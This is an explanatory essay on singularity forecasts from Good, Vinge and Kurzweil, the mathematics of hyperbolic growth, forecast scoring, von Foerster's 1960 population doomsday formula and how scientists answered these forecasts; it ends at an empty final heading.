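# Why scientists were slow to criticise singularity forecasts, and how forecasters judge them

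## What does a singularity forecast claim?

A singularity forecast is a prediction that technological progress will accelerate itself until humans can no longer understand or control it. Most forecasts expect machine intelligence to drive the process, and most name a date. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in 1983. A 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil helped to spread it. The word had an earlier use in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical change so fast that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity".

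Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function stops having a finite value. For example, 1 divided by x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. In a singularity forecast, the quantity that grows is technology, intelligence or the rate of progress. It matters which one the forecaster means, because a criticism that refutes one version may not apply to another.

### Three claims under one name

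In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

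Good had sketched the steps leading to the explosion three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably then produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. In the 1965 paper he used the same reasoning against B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody needs a machine as clever as a man when there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Much of the forecast depends on that "probably", because the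 explosion requires the step from human level to far beyond it to be short. Chalmers later set out this point as a formal argument with premises that a critic can deny one by one.

Good's mechanism does not imply a particular date. Researchers still use his term, usually with more detail about which part of the loop the machines take over. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three cases. In the first, the explosion runs on better software alone. The second also needs better chip designs, and the third needs AI to improve chip production as well.

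*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argues that prediction has a limit because people will have to throw away their old models of the world once greater-than-human intelligence arrives. Vinge listed four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would, he argued, be to humans roughly what humans are to animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice this limit, since their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could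 not describe.

This makes for an odd sort of forecast. It puts a date on the moment after which forecasting fails, so even a believer can say little about what anyone should observe afterwards. (Vinge speculated about it anyway, and at some length.)

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) proposes a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology as a whole, like biological evolution before it, advances exponentially. He puts the doubling time at ten years for the rate of technical innovation and about one year for the power of information technology. At the first rate, he writes, the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the next as 40 and the next as 80, so ten decades come to 20,460. Kurzweil predicts superhuman machines as one result of this trend, which he traces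 back to the origin of life. Whether the historical data support the trend is disputed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had made an early singularity forecast himself, compared the three positions in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that their modest forms support one another: change speeds up, smarter minds would make the future much stranger, and smarter minds could make still smarter ones. Their strong forms, however, contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, unchanged past the arrival of superhuman AI. That forecast contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see past that point. It also contradicts Good, because superhuman designers would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers.

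Objections to singularity forecasts also may not apply equally to all of them. Evidence that chip improvement has slowed counts against Kurzweil's curve, but it would at most delay the start of the intelligence explosion Good described. A proof that intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level would refute Good's argument but leave intact a fair amount of the ordinary technological progress Kurzweil forecasts.

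### Why only some growth reaches infinity

An exponential curve never goes vertical, though popular accounts often describe the singularity as the point where one does. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve goes vertical at a finite time.

Chalmers quotes an example from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In the example, computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are machines running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then work twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth in which the first doubling also takes two years.

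| Doubling | Size reached | Exponential: this doubling takes | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic: this doubling takes | Hyperbolic: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 16 times | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
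| 10th | 1,024 times | 2 years | 20 years | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |

If a quantity grows hyperbolically and first doubles in two years, its doubling times in years form the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 4. The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into four years and has no finite value at the end of the fourth. A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every two years, is still finite on any future date.

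Both patterns follow from one equation in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. When r = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and A grows without limit as time approaches some finite t*. The table's hyperbolic columns show the case r = 2, whose solution is A = 1/(k(t* − t)), so A doubles each time the time left before t* halves.

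Human population roughly followed the halving pattern in the second millennium, according to ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013). A 1960 formula extended the pattern until the population became infinite.

Forethought shows that some growth falls between the two patterns, eventually overtaking every exponential without becoming infinite at any finite time. One example is "double exponential" growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. This is the fastest growth that Kurzweil says he often finds in his data, and he states twice in his opening chapter that growth rates will stay finite. So the best-known singularity forecast contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Fitting a hyperbola to data gives a date for the singularity, t*, but with an exponential or double exponential the forecaster has to choose a level that counts as the singularity and read off the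 year in which the curve reaches it.

Forethought also doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth will hit some limit before t*, as a growing population does when it becomes crowded, so a hyperbola can at best fit part of the growth, though that part could still be very large. Chalmers likewise thinks physical limits rule out infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near them.

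### The dates

Chalmers lists four forecasts, which he uses to show how cautious his own timescale is.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Expired |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | A singularity | By 2021 | Expired; disowned by its author before 2010 |
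| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Open |

The table makes these forecasts look more alike than they are. Good wrote only that his machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and he labelled his conclusions as mainly personal opinion. In a 1962 essay he had suggested 1978, warning that he might be wrong. Vinge made two forecasts in the same paper. The abstract predicts the technological means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Later in the paper, in response to the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky marked his article obsolete, and according to Chalmers he no longer endorses its estimate or the hardware extrapolation behind it.

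Kurzweil also gives two dates, and Chalmers's list includes only the earlier one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) states them as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the Singularity itself, when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, it would confirm the first forecast without showing whether the second was right.

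Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. His argument required only that it arrive "within centuries".

### How forecasters keep score

Professional and tournament forecasters use a few terms to judge claims about the future. To estimate whether a bridge due to open this year will open on time, a forecaster would start with earlier bridges of similar size and difficulty. These comparable cases are the *reference class*, and the share of them that opened on time is the *base rate*. Choosing the class takes judgement, since a different set of bridges may well give a different rate.

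*Resolution* means settling the question as true or false under rules fixed beforehand. "Ordinary traffic will cross the bridge by 31 December" is a better question than "The bridge will be finished", because people could disagree about whether a bridge that is still being painted is finished.

Suppose one forecaster gives the opening a probability of 90%, another gives 50%, and the bridge does not open. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The confident forecaster scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the other 0.5² = 0.25. Lower is better. Had the bridge opened, the confident forecaster would have scored 0.01 and the cautious one 0.25 again, so confidence pays when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles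 every figure.)

One bridge proves little about either of them. With many questions, we can check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. A *track record* is a set of earlier forecasts that have come due and been scored.

### Why singularity forecasts are hard to check

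Most of these methods assume many questions that resolve soon. Good's deadline was thirty-five years away when he published it, and Kurzweil's Singularity was forty years away. A forecaster working at that range may get only one or two results in a lifetime, which is too few to show calibration, and they arrive too late to learn from. Nearer milestones help a little. Kurzweil gave some, including hardware able to emulate human intelligence in a supercomputer by the end of the 2000s and software models of that intelligence by the mid-2020s. But a forecaster could be right about the hardware and wrong about everything that is supposed to follow from it.

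It can also be hard to tell whether the forecast event has happened. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, but a referee could not apply that definition. He seems aware of the difficulty. In an invented dialogue in the book, a character asks how she will recognise the Singularity's approach, and he tells her to look out for a million e-mails in her in-box. Chalmers is more careful and requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The probabilities are often vague too. "More probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%, which would earn very different Brier scores.

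A base rate is also hard to find because, by the forecasters' own account, nothing like the singularity has happened before. Vinge conceded that he could offer only analogies for what follows the event, and he chose the rise of humankind, which is a reference class with one member. A sceptic can propose a larger class, such as past predictions of imminent thinking machines, and a believer can answer with past technologies that improved exponentially. These two classes give very different starting estimates, and there is no rule for deciding which is correct.

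Finally, no single discipline covers the whole claim. Kurzweil's argument draws on chip manufacture, brain scanning, genetics, nanotechnology, economics and cosmology, and he thanks sixteen expert readers for checking the science, each in a field or two. A neuroscientist might refute the chapter on the brain as too optimistic, but judging the predicted date also requires a view on transistor costs and the future of software.

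## How did scientists answer a singularity forecast printed in Science in 1960?

In November 1960 *Science* printed a singularity forecast that a single discipline could judge. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their forecast rested on a process that speeds itself up and named a date, though it did not involve thinking machines. Demographers and mathematicians attacked it within months. It can also be checked against the population counts made since then, which gives it a track record that most singularity forecasts lack.

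### From coalitions to infinity

Biologists usually assumed that growth per head falls as a population gets denser, because its members compete for food and attract predators. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first and then level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought humans might be an exception. People can communicate and so form coalitions against famine, disease and other hazards. If a larger population makes a more effective coalition, growth per head should rise as the population grows.

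Let N be the population. Its yearly increase, dN/dt, is N multiplied by the growth per head. The 1960 paper modelled growth per head as proportional to a power of N, and the power that fitted the data was very close to 1. Taking the power as 1 gives dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant. This is the growth equation from the previous section with r = 2.

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) shows why this equation leads to infinity by tracking 1/N instead of N. When N grows at the rate aN², 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so its graph is a straight line that must reach zero at some date t*. As 1/N approaches zero, N grows without limit.

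With the exponent left free, the solution is N = K/(t* − t)ᵐ, and the data have to supply K, t* and m. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical error across the estimates was about 7%. For 1960 the time remaining is 66.87 years, which raised to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion people. The authors gave the final date an error of five and a half years either way, so the data could not have picked out a day. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November.

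The population's doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/0.99)) times the time remaining until the singularity, or about half of it. Doubling therefore takes about fifty years when a century remains and about five years when a decade remains.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" presented its date as a short extrapolation. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the curve had to be extended only 4% past the last observation. That is short if measured in years, but not if measured in doublings of the population. The formula gives about five doublings between the time of Christ and 1960, and infinitely many in the 67 years after that.

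### The letters and the replies

The press responded before scientists did. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared two weeks after the paper. *Time* and *The New York Times* also ran stories, according to SciTechDaily (2026), and the forecast became the subject of a series of *Pogo* comic strips.

Scientists responded in 1961. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of the main publications on his university website, records two batches of letters in *Science*. Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026), the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues had taken the paper as a joke, and he received a cheeky reply.

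Some critics went beyond ridicule and raised specific objections. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), demographers objected to the exotic prediction, the lack of a supporting model and a "suspicious simplicity". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that critics also doubted such growth was physically possible and objected that the formula left out economic and technological adaptation.

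The complaint about technology is only partly fair, because the paper's premise was that people would always develop the technology to feed themselves. The complaint about the missing model is stronger. The paper did offer a mechanism, cooperation between people, but cooperation doesn't imply that growth per head should rise in proportion to population, and the only evidence for that step was that the curve fitted. The authors had also merged births and deaths into one number, which turned out to matter a great deal.

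They published a further reply in April 1962, titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper could be read as either. Its subtitle said that population would approach infinity in November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth has not followed that pattern, so on this reading an uneventful November 2026 would not refute the paper. But in the body of the paper they wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that they expected technology to keep up for at least three more generations. Anyone judging whether the prediction came true would have had to ask them which version they meant.

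It is not clear that the three authors would have given a straight answer. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois, found that von Foerster alone wrote the replies to the letters, although *Science* credited them to all three. The paper's most famous line says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". The three had originally planned to have them "choke", and the change made the line funnier. Von Foerster, who had trained as a stage magician, never admitted in print to any trick.

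At least once, he mistook a deadpan joke for an attack. The editor of *Science* sent him a letter that the journal planned to print, and he wrote a withering rebuttal. At the last moment he learned that the letter was itself a joke, and he had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

MacEachern does not claim to have settled what von Foerster intended. Von Foerster never wrote about human population again, and his files contain no admission of what he meant. They include a long letter from a woman in Nova Scotia who blamed overpopulation on laws and doctors that left women with no real choice about having children. He replied that he agreed with all she said, and he kept the correspondence until he died. MacEachern tentatively suggests that von Foerster was counting on people to lower the birth rate once they were free to. Von Foerster's paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat-like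 control on population, which would at first have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

The exact day was a joke, and the prediction that people would be squeezed to death probably was too, but the data, the fit and the worry about birth rates look sincere. This hardly matters for scoring the forecast, because the formula gives a population figure for every year whether or not it was meant seriously.

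It is easier to explain why the critics responded quickly. The paper contained 24 data points and an explicit equation, and it appeared in a journal their discipline read, so each critic could attack whichever step he disliked without first working out what the claim was. But a comic strip had also given the paper publicity, and a single case cannot show how much of the response was due to that and how much to the claim being testable. Later singularity forecasts often gave specialists far fewer specifics to criticise, which may be part of why many went unanswered.

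### Ahead of schedule

For about thirty years the formula did better than its critics. The table compares the formula's values for the start of four years with the dates when world population passed round numbers, as given in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
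| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

In 1974 and 1987, the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula had predicted. James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987), both published in *Science*, noted this at the time.

In an October 2026 essay for *Science*, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara, writes that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily, the formula outperformed most demographers through the 1980s. The formula also gave figures that were too low, by about 12% in 1974, but conventional projections were even lower.

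The formula was used in some unexpected places because of its good record. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited it, usually without questioning it. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it prominently when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. It was also cited in a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, to argue that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

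The formula then failed, though accounts differ on when. TechSpot says it tracked population closely until the late 1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates a growing divergence from the same period. SciTechDaily says population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms says population was still ahead of it in 1994, halfway to the forecast date.

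Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the size of the population from its growth rate. Between 1974 and 1987 the world's population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula called for about 2.2%. The formula was already wrong about the growth rate, but the population had been far enough above the curve to stay above it despite growing more slowly. By 1993 the curve had caught up, so the formula's figure of 5.5 billion was about right that year. Comparing only the totals would therefore have made the formula look most accurate just before it failed badly.

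The doubling times show the break from the formula more plainly. The population took 47 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion, compared with the formula's 50. The next doubling should have taken about 27 years, reaching 8 billion around 2001, but it took 48. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020 and roughly two trillion for a month before the forecast date. TechSpot puts the actual figure for November 2026 at about 8.3 billion.

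### What the critics knew and what they missed

Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that the great acceleration in population growth came mainly from fewer deaths rather than more births. Better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs kept alive children who would earlier have died. But such gains run out as early deaths become rare, and parents who can expect their children to live usually have smaller families. Von Foerster mistook this one-time gain for a permanent feedback, and he could not have seen the difference in a formula that tracked only the total population.

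This argument also shows that the endpoint was impossible. In the formula, annual growth per head is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the endpoint. The rate is 1.5% in 1960, about 5% in 2007, and 99% in November 2025, with one year left. To reach 99%, even if nobody died, every female on Earth, from infants to the very old, would have to have nearly two babies a year.

The critics therefore had good reason to call the forecast absurd. Spears says that demographers already understood the source of the growth, and that there was never any reason to expect it to stay so fast. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia who has long studied population, is kinder to von Foerster. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," he told Popular Science. Cohen says the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, and nobody knew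 it at the time.

Demographers could know that the acceleration in population growth had to end without knowing that it would end soon, and their low projections suggest that many of them also underestimated how strong it still was. Knowing that the curve must break before 2026 did not help them predict the population in 1975. For that they needed good estimates of how quickly death rates would fall and how soon birth rates would follow. The curve predicted the population totals better than they did, even though it didn't model births or deaths.

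Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for lasting features of the world. He notes that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected the present-day population by the year 1000. TechSpot adds that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s, a few years after the paper appeared. The older evidence for the link is also uncertain, because early population figures are estimates based on scarce archaeological remains and assumptions about land use and technology.

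Yakovenko's refit supports Birchenall on this point. Using data to 2023, he finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, growth was much slower and followed a different curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. If he is right, the pattern that the 1960 paper presented as two thousand years old began only around 1700 and ended about forty years after the paper appeared.

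Yakovenko modifies the curve so that it no longer reaches infinity, and predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. The United Nations expects around 10 billion people by 2100, according to Nautilus. The current figure of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's peak, although he fitted World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's. Birchenall parodies this kind of extrapolation by applying Japan's yearly population loss of 0.77% to the whole world, and calculates that the planet will be empty on Tuesday, 5 May 3108.

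A more generous reading is that the forecast failed because the warning worked. Von Foerster and his co-authors asked for the birth rate to be halved, and today it is slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers at a Vienna conference marking the date discussed whether predicting a catastrophe can help to prevent it. They had real examples, such as the action that followed warnings about the ozone layer. The case for von Foerster's paper is weak. Spears points out that birth rates have been falling nearly everywhere for decades, and he thinks they would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies that the overpopulation panic encouraged. An article in *Science* is unlikely to have contributed much to the decline if forced sterilisation made little difference to it.

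Birchenall recommends the same caution for forecasts about artificial intelligence, according to *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, a report in the Italian newspaper Alto Adige. He argues that current progress can be real and significant without leading to ever-accelerating growth. That is a fair warning to anyone who extrapolates from a trend, as Kurzweil later did with technology. The sceptics of 1961 needed a warning too, because although they were right about 2026, anyone who relied on their projections would have planned for too few people for about thirty years.

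## Were scientists in fact slow to respond to forecasts of an AI singularity?

Demographers responded to von Foerster's formula within months, in the journal that had published it. Good's 1965 article on the intelligence explosion received far less attention. In 2010, Chalmers described it as "largely unappreciated at the time" and added that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly neglected the subject since then. People discussed it instead on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute.

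Chalmers had a reason to stress the neglect, since he was writing partly to bring the subject to the attention of philosophers and scientists. His evidence is also thin, consisting of his own impression and a footnote of exceptions. The footnote lists six works by four academics: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The earliest dates from 1988, twenty-three years after Good. (Elsewhere Chalmers mentions a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked out what would happen if machines sped up their own design.) Most of these people found the prospect plausible. Hofstadter was the sceptic among them, at least about forecasts that it would happen within a few decades.

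Academics had written a great deal on whether a machine could think. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, four years before Good's paper, that Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond any machine. Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle, Ned Block and Roger Penrose followed with other objections between 1972 and 1994. Chalmers treats all of these as objections to his first premise, that there will be human-level AI. If one of them showed that no machine could match what people do, an intelligence explosion could never start. But hardly any academics examined the step Good had added, from a machine as clever as its designers to one far cleverer.

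### Quick answers in informal places

The response sped up after Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Searle reviewed it that April in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had emphasised Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, so Searle explained how it worked. It examined 200 million positions a second, scored the final ones using about 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the best score. In Searle's view this was not playing chess, because the symbols meant nothing to the computer. He argued that a man who knew no chess could follow the same rules in a locked room and win games without understanding the game.

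Searle's wider complaint was that Kurzweil confused simulating a thing with duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of digestion will not digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. That is a serious objection to moving one's mind onto a computer, as Kurzweil expected people to do. It weakens the forecast of superhuman machines much less, because Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would. Those abilities would be enough for an intelligence explosion. A machine that designed better chips would still produce them even if it didn't understand what a chip is. Searle, a leading philosopher, had therefore responded within months, but he had not disputed Kurzweil's dates.

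Hofstadter, best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, challenged the forecast itself. He organised a symposium on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and another at Stanford on 1 April 2000. *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, an announcement on the technology news site Slashdot, said the question was whether computers would overtake people "intellectually and spiritually" in the next few decades. One reader noticed the date and the lack of posted abstracts, and concluded that the event was an April Fool's joke.

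Scientists did respond, and their response included some of the best technical criticism of the period. John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection), said that researchers understood intelligence only slightly and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the field to fusion power, where five decades of work and billions of dollars had not made up for the theory that physicists lacked. Kurzweil had claimed in his talk that something like Moore's law applies to software as well as to chips. When Holland asked him why, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

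John Koza, another specialist in evolving programs, said that in his experience it took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC, to evolve a program that did roughly what a brain does in one second. He thought this a huge obstacle. One reply is the point Kurzweil made about his own speech-recognition software, that a program has to learn a skill only once and then anyone can copy it. Koza's figure therefore measures the computation needed to develop a program, and is little guide to how much a finished machine would need to run.

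Hofstadter had picked a panel on which nobody believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. This set aside Searle's dispute and let the speakers argue about timing. Kurzweil and Moravec expected rapid progress, while Holland and Koza expected it to be slow. But the computer scientist Bill Joy had come to argue that humanity should give up dangerous technologies altogether, and that debate took up part of the afternoon. The event produced recordings rather than papers, so a researcher who wanted to build on Holland's question about software had no paper to cite.

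Six years later, Hofstadter was still sceptical of Kurzweil but had also become dissatisfied with the sceptics. He spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's summary of the talk, reports that he doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality, but worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, written by an attendee, says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

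Sebastian Thrun's talk at the same summit was an example of what bothered him. Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, talked mostly about Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a race sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. He said little about the singularity itself. The attendee counted him among the most rigorous speakers of the day, understandably, since he kept to what his laboratory had built. But this left discussion of the forecast to people with less practical knowledge of AI.

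Some AI researchers did think about the singularity in their own time. In *What about the Singularity?*, a short note on his personal web page, Benjamin Kuipers (2006) wrote that his field's technologies terrified him on some days. He imagined his laboratory finishing a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everyone going off to celebrate with the computers still running. If the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, it gets over 8,200 years of thinking in the 72 hours until Monday noon. Kuipers guessed that it would go insane from boredom, so he did not worry much. The calculation assumes what critics dispute, that a machine with human-level ability would run at that speed and could make progress by thinking alone. Still, the note shows that an AI researcher could consider the idea worth writing about on his website without making it a subject for a journal.

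### The professional bodies

In June 2008, less than three years after *The Singularity Is Near*, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity. No single discipline covers the claim, so the editors divided it among specialists. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about machine consciousness, the physicist Richard Jones about nanotechnology, the roboticist Rodney Brooks about robots and Hanson about economics. Vinge also contributed. Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil had extended far beyond chips, told the magazine that the singularity would never happen. This response was prompt by the standards of the subject and came from real specialists, but it appeared in a magazine, not an academic journal. Even Chalmers's short list of academic discussion, a footnote of six works, includes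 one of these magazine articles, Hanson's.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, took up the question at about the same time. Its president at the time, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. In the interim report that August, the chairs wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. But the panel thought it was worth doing more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted the society to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable.

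The panel's view deserves weight because the panel brought together working AI researchers and asked them the right question. However, the report is short and gives very little of the reasoning behind its conclusion. A reader who believed Good's argument would have learned that the experts disagreed, but not which step they rejected. The president also chose the panel's members, so the report cannot show what share of the field agreed.

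### Into the journals

Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and then gave versions of the talk at several universities. By November 2009, before Chalmers had published the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had criticised it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He objected that the argument begins with trends in computing power and ends with conclusions about intelligence, and that Chalmers had not specified how computing power turns into intelligence. Chalmers had said that this would need more work. The objection is stronger against forecasts that rely on hardware than against Chalmers, who in the published article calls software the main bottleneck and hardware a poor guide.

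Chalmers's article came out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the replies followed because an editor solicited them. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls that he and Chalmers agreed at the closing party of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson to ask philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists and science-fiction writers for comments, to which Chalmers would respond. The journal received enough invited and unsolicited pieces to fill two special issues in 2012. Chalmers counted 26 contributions in his reply. Awret describes eight of the contributors as AI researchers, including Drew McDermott, Murray Shanahan and Marcus Hutter, and they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Neuroscience was less represented, and Susan Greenfield was the main critic from that field. Kurzweil also contributed.

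The editors of a planned book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, also took up Chalmers's complaint. In November 2010 they quoted it on their website, in *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), and hoped that the book would help to change the situation he described. The academic publisher Springer published it in 2012, with critical commentaries alongside the essays. So within two years of Chalmers's article the subject had a sizeable scholarly literature, much of which existed because a few people had asked for it. That suggests many academics already had views on the singularity but lacked a respectable place to publish them. It does not show that attitudes had changed generally, and in December 2012 the blog Philosophical Disquisitions still reported that some people treated the idea with derision.

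Academics were slow to address the intelligence explosion in journal articles between 1965 and 2010, AI researchers and neuroscientists more so than philosophers. After 1999, however, critics usually responded to forecasts within a year or so in reviews, talks, magazines or blogs. Because these responses were informal, critics could mostly ignore one another, and they did not build up a shared list of objections that forecasters had to answer. For example, Holland asked in 2000 why software should improve like hardware, and ten years later Chalmers was still introducing the software bottleneck as his own view.

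### Etzioni's survey and what it asked

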